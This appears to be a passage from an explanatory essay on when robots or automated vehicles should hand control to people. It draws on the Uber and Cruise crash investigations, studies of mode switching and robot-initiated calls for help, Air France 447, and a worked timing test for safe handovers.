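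The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. By then, braking within its limit could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact and began a gradual slowdown.

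The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking in time.

The operator was trained, and investigators found no sign of fatigue or drug impairment. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. While the car was moving that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone. The NTSB said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

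Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the fleet's 37 earlier recorded crashes and incidents, no test car had hit a pedestrian. By the rule of three, 50,000 clean trips would show only that such collisions happened less than about once in 17,000 trips. The cars on those trips also carried at least one person who could intervene, and two until about five months before the crash. The record therefore reflects the software and its operators together, and is little evidence of what the software would do when the operator wasn't looking.

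The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, with its own radar and camera, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a test track with a real car and a dummy.

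An independent override must be able to detect danger and be allowed to act on it. In the simulation, the Volvo system started to brake 1.4 seconds before the impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The Volvo system's advantage came partly from better sensing and partly from braking at once, whereas Uber's software waited.

The NTSB also criticised Uber's decision to remove the second operator, who could have noticed the hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. Nobody can calculate how likely a second operator was to do either, so the crash doesn't show which layer would have helped more. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored both layers. It changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo system could stay on, put two people in each car, and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

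### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The second accident involved a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) filed a report on the accident with a California regulator, including a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The published version leaves out some technical details. Koopman (2024) analyses the accident from the same document, so his paper isn't an independent check on the facts.

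Exponent found that the first impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The taxi's serious mistake came afterwards, when its software had to choose between staying where it was and pulling over to clear the road. The choice depended on which part of the car had been hit, which the collision detector worked out from the software's record of where nearby objects had been just before the impact. By then the woman was lying on the ground, and the laser sensors that the detector relied on detected only her raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the set response was to pull over.

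The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. It set off again, partly because the map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, and reached 7.7 mph. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

The taxi finally stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software registered as a fault requiring an immediate stop. The collision detector had failed because it depended on the same object tracking that had lost the woman. The wheel sensors didn't depend on that tracking, so they could detect a problem, but only after the taxi had dragged her.

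According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one remote assistant recalled seeing and hearing the bumps, and another saw the taxi pulling over. The law firm that led the investigation could not interview either assistant to confirm this. Even if the notes are accurate, the assistants had little chance to help, because the taxi came to its final stop less than nine seconds after the impact.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million. At those rates, the chance of such a collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so either Cruise was unlucky to have one or its estimate was too low. Road testing could hardly have settled the matter beforehand, because by the rule of three, ruling out a rate of once in 10 million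 miles takes 30 million miles without such a collision.

Cruise also said this was its first injury to a pedestrian. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, counted five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, in its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025). The summary does not date the collisions, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

The accident also shows how hard it is to estimate L. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the taxi had moved after the collision. According to Koopman, many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company then cut 24% of its workforce. By January 2025 it had stopped operating. The accident may not have been the only reason, and the company's handling of the regulators made matters worse, but an estimate based on repairs and medical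 bills would have been far too low.

### Should people handle the edge cases?

Common advice is to let robots do the routine work and leave the edge cases to people. Both investigations support part of this. An attentive driver could probably have avoided hitting the woman in Tempe, and Exponent concluded that an alert driver in San Francisco would have realised the car had hit something and checked before driving on.

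But both findings are about people who are paying attention. Supervisors are least vigilant when failures are rare, and the Tempe operator had to notice the hazard without any warning from the software. The advice is sound if the person is already driving, or if someone or something else identifies the edge case in time, but not if a supervisor has to watch thousands of uneventful runs and catch the one that goes wrong.

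Companies can sometimes identify risky runs beforehand. Suppose that in the load-carrying example, 90% of edge cases occur in 10% of the runs, such as those through a corridor where builders are at work. The company could have a person drive those runs and supervise the rest. Averaged over all runs, the person's time would cost 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = $2.80 a run. Edge cases would add $9 from the corridor and $2.25 from elsewhere, for a total of $14.05. This is less than using either mode for every run without an override. If the company adds the override that shares the robot's blind spots, the total falls to $6.60, about the same as supervising every run with a good override.

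### Foreseeable and unforeseeable edge cases

A protective override suits hazards that designers can describe in advance in terms a sensor can measure, such as an object closer than the stopping distance or a force above a set limit. Designers don't need to predict how the hazard will arise. For example, an override that brakes for any solid object in the robot's path doesn't need to classify the object as a pedestrian or a bicycle.

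By this standard, the hazard in Tempe was foreseeable. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and Uber had trained them for it. The company's software couldn't handle this hazard, and Uber relied on the operators to respond instead.

Other edge cases involve no measurable danger. A hospital robot might bring a patient her usual breakfast on the morning of an operation, when she has to fast. It moves slowly, touches nobody and puts the tray down gently, so an override has nothing to detect. A novelty score may not help either, because the room, the tray and the patient all look familiar. A nurse who knows about the operation would see the problem, but only if the robot checked with her first. The designer can't list every such mistake, but can have the robot ask a person before it does anything that would be hard to undo.

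The San Francisco accident falls between these cases. Cruise's engineers could not reasonably have predicted the exact chain of events, which involved a second car, a woman lying too low for the sensors and an error in the map. But they could have specified the general situation, in which the car has hit something and its own location is uncertain. The taxi had already stopped, so it could have stayed there and called for help, though this would have blocked a lane. Cruise later changed the software, and according to its recall report the new version would have kept the taxi stationary.

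## Who should decide when to change mode, and what goes wrong in the change?

A driverless taxi that stops after a collision and calls for help has decided to hand over control, but on many robots a person changes the mode by pressing a button. The evidence is thin, but it favours letting the person decide and the robot ask for a change, except when the person couldn't respond in time. The change is also risky, because people need time to take over, may not notice that the mode has changed, and sometimes fight the robot for the controls.

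### Person, robot or either

*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) compares three arrangements for changing mode. In human-initiated switching, only the operator can change the mode. In robot-initiated switching, only the software can. In mixed-initiative switching, either can.

The person usually knows best what they are trying to do, and can choose a convenient moment to take over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, add that people are sensitive to timing, so a robot that requires their input at scattered moments burdens them and can make its own motion unstable. In their method, a person takes over a driving robot when it drives badly, then hands back control. The robot learns both from these interventions and from the times when the person leaves it alone, which suggest that its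 driving was good enough. It learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of human driving.

If the person decides when to switch modes, they have to keep watching the robot to know when to step in. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that this is impractical when a few people look after many robots. Robot-initiated switching frees people to do other work, provided the robot detects when it needs them. Mixed switching, in which either can change the mode, adds a backup in case the operator passes out or loses the connection, but it also lets each undo the other's decisions.

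### Switching in a disaster-response test

Chiou and colleagues tested these arrangements on a small wheeled robot with two modes. In manual mode, the operator drove it with a joypad while watching a camera picture and a map. In supervisory mode, the operator clicked on a destination and the robot drove there.

The robot's switching rule compares its progress with that of an ideal driver. A route planner works out how fast the robot would be moving towards its goal if there were no unexpected obstacles or sensor errors. The shortfall in speed at each moment is e, and the software smooths it over time:

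Eₜ = α · eₜ + (1 − α) · Eₜ₋₁

When E becomes too large, control passes to whichever party isn't driving. Chiou and colleagues replayed earlier trials to find the settings that best matched when people had chosen to switch, which were α = 0.06 and a threshold of about 0.07 metres per second. The robot's limited acceleration caps e at 0.1, so if the robot stands still, E rises to 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ) after n updates and passes the threshold at the twentieth. A brief pause therefore doesn't trigger a switch. Reversing doesn't trigger one either, because the driver is probably backing out of a tight spot.

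In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. The researchers hindered the robot in one area by adding noise to its laser scanner, and the operator in another by setting puzzles about rotated objects. In the second experiment, 12 people used a real robot to search a university building for hazard signs and toys representing victims. An unexpected box and shiny surfaces hindered the robot's navigation, while the operators had to stop and sketch their findings on a floor plan.

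| | Manual only | Person switches | Either switches | Robot switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time | Not tested | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Simulation: workload score | Not tested | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Simulation: switches per trial | None | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Real robot: time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s | Not tested |
| Real robot: workload score | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 | Not tested |
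| Real robot: switches per trial | None | 9.1 | 15.1 | Not tested |

The simulation seems to favour letting the robot, as well as the person, change mode. People finished significantly faster with mixed switching, and they solved the puzzles as quickly as when they had nothing else to do. But they had done the human-initiated trials seven months before the others, so practice may explain part of the gain.

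The second experiment varied the order of the modes to balance out practice, and the advantage disappeared. Human-initiated switching was significantly faster than manual driving alone, by about 10%. Mixed switching fell between them and did not differ significantly from either. With only 12 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Chiou and colleagues blame a "conflict for control". The rule was based on the assumption that the operator was heading for the centre of a room, but some operators moved closer to a hazard sign to read it, or needed time to squeeze past the box. The software registered poor progress and took over, and the operators took control back. The robot made 3.4 switches per trial, and the operators made about 11.7, up from 9.1 when they alone could switch. Trials in which the robot switched more often also took longer, but this doesn't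 prove the switches caused the delay, since the rule is designed to trigger a switch when the operator is struggling.

Neither experiment tested autonomy alone. The group's earlier study did, and human-initiated switching outperformed either mode alone in several circumstances. In all three studies, the person and the robot had difficulties at different points, a condition under which switching should help most. Switching would probably help less in a task that suits one mode throughout.

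People may also switch more than they need to. Those who switched often in one condition of the simulation also did so in the other, and the number of switches had no clear relation to performance. Some of the switching may come from habit or a wish to be in control.

### A switch in the middle of a task

Even a well-timed switch can leave the person or robot taking over unprepared to continue the task. A robot that takes over halfway through pouring a drink may need to compute a new plan, and may not know which steps the person has already completed. *Toward Seamless Transitions Between Shared Control and Supervised Autonomy in Robotic Assistance* (Bustamante, Quere and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to avoid these problems for EDAN, a wheelchair-mounted arm from the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

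EDAN's user steers with a joystick or muscle signals, either of which gives the software three numbers at a time. The software divides a task into phases and changes what the numbers control from one phase to the next. While the user brings a bottle towards a mug, the three numbers move the bottle through space. Once the bottle is in position, two of the numbers tilt it and the third raises or lowers it. The software also limits the tilt until the bottle is over the mug, so that the user doesn't pour water on the table.

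If the user presses a button, a program called the automaton supplies the three numbers instead. At each step, it calculates where a set of possible commands would move the hand and chooses the command that brings the robot closest to the next phase. The phases and limits stay the same, so the robot can start moving at once without a new plan. The software ignores the user's steering until the user presses the button again to take back control. Users might hand over control when they are tired or trust the robot with the next step. DLR's *Supervised autonomy to increase ease of use* lists workload and trust among the reasons to change the robot's level of autonomy.

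The automaton poured successfully in 44 of 45 trials on EDAN, and opened a drawer in all 15. It was about as fast as an expert user, and faster at bringing the bottle to the mug. But the expert was one of the researchers and had no motor impairment, and the paper includes no user study. The researchers also started each trial by pressing the button themselves, and chose the starting positions. The automaton often failed from less favourable positions, for example because the arm would hit itself. Sharing one description of the task between modes makes the switch smooth, but doesn't ensure that the robot can finish from wherever the person stops.

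### How a robot decides to call for help

EDAN changes mode only when its user asks. In ThriftyDAgger, from Hoque and colleagues, the robot decides when to call a person. The method belongs to a family in which robots learn from people's corrections, but its rule for calling a person can also run while the robot is doing its job.

The robot first computes a novelty score from the disagreement between several copies of its policy. This misses situations that are familiar but unforgiving, such as moving a spoon close to someone's mouth. ThriftyDAgger therefore adds a risk score based on the chance of finishing the task. In simplified form,

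risk = 1 − P × γᵏ

where P is the estimated chance of success, k is the number of steps to the goal, and γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the goal is 50 steps away, a robot that is certain to succeed has a risk score of 0.39, and one with an even chance has a score of 0.70. The γ term makes a distant goal look riskier than a near one, even when the robot would reach both.

The robot calls for human help if either score exceeds its threshold. It uses the risk score only in familiar situations, because a network that estimates the chance of success can't be trusted far from its training data.

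The thresholds depend on how much attention the person can give. If the person can respond to calls in 1% of steps, the software sets each threshold so that 99% of the robot's earlier scores fall below it. Since either score can trigger a call, between 1% and 2% of those earlier steps would have triggered one. This keeps the number of calls manageable but doesn't make the robot safe. If 5% of its steps are dangerous and the person has time for only 1%, the robot will take many of the dangerous ones without help.

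A stricter rule returns control to the robot. The robot's proposed action must be close to what the person is doing, and its risk score must be below the median of its earlier scores. Suppose the robot calls the person when its risk score passes 0.7, and the median is 0.4. If the score drifts between 0.68 and 0.72, control would pass back and forth under a single threshold of 0.7. With the second threshold, the person keeps control at least until the score falls below 0.4.

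Longer interventions also waste less time on switching. Hoque and colleagues estimate the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, I is the number of actions in each, and L is the time lost in switching to the person and back, counted in steps. If L is 20, ten interventions of five actions give a burden of 10 × 25 = 250. Two interventions of 25 actions involve the same amount of driving, but the burden is only 2 × 45 = 90.

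A robot using ThriftyDAgger could call for help as it worked, and it succeeded in every trial of a simulated peg-insertion task and a real cable-routing task. These results measure the combined performance of the robot and its helper. In a user study, ten people looked after three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80% compared with the next best method.

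### What has followed since 2021

Both scores come from networks that can be wrong, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the method works only as well as those scores. The scores also change as the robot learns. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) argues that a fixed uncertainty threshold can't adapt as the robot improves, and proposes training the software to predict when a person would step in.

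*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) judges the robot by its results instead. A separate model uses the camera picture and the instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls for help when this estimate falls or stops rising. A check on recent progress detects a fall, such as from 0.6 to 0.3 when the robot drops a cup. A check over a longer period detects that the robot is stuck, for example when it keeps missing the cup and the estimate stays around 0.4. The model needs no access to the robot's policy, so the settings can stay the same when the policy changes.

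On four simulated tasks, the best settings gave a balanced accuracy of at least 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs in which the robot called and the share of successful runs in which it didn't. ThriftyDAgger's best score was lower on every task. However, a call counts as correct even if it comes after the robot has dropped the cup. The robot can still learn from a call that late, but the call can't prevent the drop. Li and colleagues measured the delay separately.

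*LAMS* (Tao, 2025) uses a language model to choose modes in a narrower sense, selecting which of a robot arm's movements the joystick controls. Users otherwise make this choice by hand. The model needs no demonstrations of the task and improves as users correct its choices. In a study with ten participants, it reduced manual switching, and people preferred it to the alternatives. The person still leads whichever mapping the model picks, so this is weak evidence for letting a language model decide whether the person or the robot should lead.

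Another recent system, described in *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), estimates the operator's mood from their face, heartbeat and arm movements. If the operator seems frustrated, stressed, tired or sad for a full second, the robot takes over one of its two arms. In a study of thirty people, one group had no help, another had help triggered by geometry, and a third had help triggered by mood. The mood group labelled 79% of their moments as focused or happy, compared with 71% in the geometry group and 57% in the group without help.

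But the software identified the operator's state correctly only 26% of the time, so the benefit may come from having help rather than from its timing. On the hardest task, placing test tubes in a rack, the mood group completed less of the work on average than the group without help (40% against 53%).

### Losing track of the mode

Liang and colleagues displayed a message whenever the robot took over an arm, but participants were concentrating on the camera picture and overlooked it. They kept trying to steer an arm that the robot was moving, which caused minor conflicts. Chiou and colleagues announced each robot-initiated switch with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen, so an operator looking elsewhere could still hear the alert.

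Pilots have long had similar problems. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) describes how pilots are left unsure what the aircraft will do next when cockpit automation has many modes, some of which can change without a direct instruction.

An operator may also know that the automation is on but misread what it is doing. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. Investigators thought the crew might have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, which is about four times as steep at a typical approach speed. They could not establish this for certain, but the design made the mistake easy. A robot with several modes needs to show what a command will do, because a small mode label is easy to miss.

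### When both act at once

A system can cause conflicts even when most users feel in charge. Bruemmer and colleagues report that most participants felt a high level of control in the early Idaho trial, even though it led to a fight for control. The designers responded by making the robot ask before taking over when it was stuck.

Another remedy is to let only one party's commands reach the motors at a time. EDAN does this, and so does Liang and colleagues' system, which checks that the operator's commands to an arm have stopped before the robot moves it. This prevents contradictory commands but not disagreement about who should be driving. Chiou's robot also had one driver at a time, but the operator and the software still took turns overruling each other.

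Its software had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before switching again, which was too short to prevent the conflict. A designer could make the wait much longer after an operator has reversed the robot's decision. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the software should try to predict the operator's new goal, and that each party should be able to refuse a handover or insist on one, but they tested neither idea.

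A stuck robot can ask before changing mode, because nothing gets worse while it waits. But a robot about to hit someone needs a protective override that acts at once, without asking.

### How long people need to take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.72 seconds between the alert or hazard and the driver's response. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers were slower when they held a device or did a task that required looking away. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the alert used sound or vibration.

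People can be slow to take back control when they are not in an emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to under such conditions.

In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after they took over. A driver who takes the wheel in three seconds may therefore not be ready for a difficult manoeuvre.

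### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally stops pilots from stalling the aircraft (flying at such a steep angle to the air that the wings lose lift). The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, in turbulence, with instruments that disagreed.

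According to the final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), the co-pilot at the controls responded at once but mainly pulled the nose up, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside its safe limits. The speed readings recovered after about a minute. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

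The stall warning may have made it harder for the crew to understand the problem. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

The pilots also had trouble sharing control with each other. The two sidesticks weren't linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. At one point the second co-pilot took control, and the first took it back almost immediately without saying so.

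The automation handed over control when it had lost information it needed, and the pilots had lost some of the same information. They had to work out what had happened while flying the aircraft, and their first actions made the situation much more dangerous. These were the problems, rather than takeover time in the usual sense. Better training in manual flying at high altitude might have helped, and so might a display that made the stall obvious. The accident doesn't show that a computer without valid speed readings would have done better.

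### A time test for handovers

A handover to a person is a safeguard only if

T_harm > t_notice + t_understand + t_act

T_harm is the time from the alert to the point when it is too late to prevent the harm, and that point comes before the harm itself. The other terms are the times the person needs to notice the alert, understand the situation, and take an action that works.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) when its software asks the driver to take over because something is blocking the lane 85 metres ahead. With hard braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so the driver must brake within (85 − 25) / 20 = 3 seconds. A driver who took the average of 2.72 seconds from Zhang and colleagues would brake with only 0.28 seconds to spare.

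A safeguard should not rely on the average time, because slower drivers would crash. If individual times were normally distributed around 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of one second, about 39% of drivers would brake too late. To give 95% of them enough time, the car must allow about 4.4 seconds and send the alert 112 metres before the obstacle. A driver as slow as the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would need the alert 539 metres before it. That driver was under no time pressure, so this distance is pessimistic for an emergency, but the software may not detect how distracted a driver is.

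A remote operator needs even more time. If the picture takes 0.25 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes as long to reach the car, the car travels another 10 metres.

Some of the cases described earlier fail this test by a wide margin. Uber's alarm in Tempe left the operator 0.2 seconds to react, and Boeing assumed pilots would respond to MCAS faster than its own test pilot had. The crew of Air France 447 noticed and acted quickly, but t_understand was longer than the time they had.

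A robot can often pass the test by stopping before it calls a person for help. A household robot that is unsure how to pick up a vase can stand still, so T_harm is practically unlimited. If it calls once the vase is already slipping from its gripper a metre above the floor, the person has less than half a second. Calling early causes more interruptions but leaves the person time to help.

When a handover fails the test, the robot must reach a safe state by itself. This is one of the main differences between SAE Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when requested, while a Level 4 system must be able to make the car safe alone. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires a fallback even when a driver is present. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, no sooner than ten seconds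 after the request. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

The safe state depends on the machine and its surroundings. A warehouse robot can brake, but a humanoid walking down stairs could fall if it froze. Designers therefore have to work out the safe state for each part of a task before the robot leads it. If the robot can't reach that state alone and a person couldn't take over in time, a person should be in control from the start, or the robot shouldn't attempt the task.
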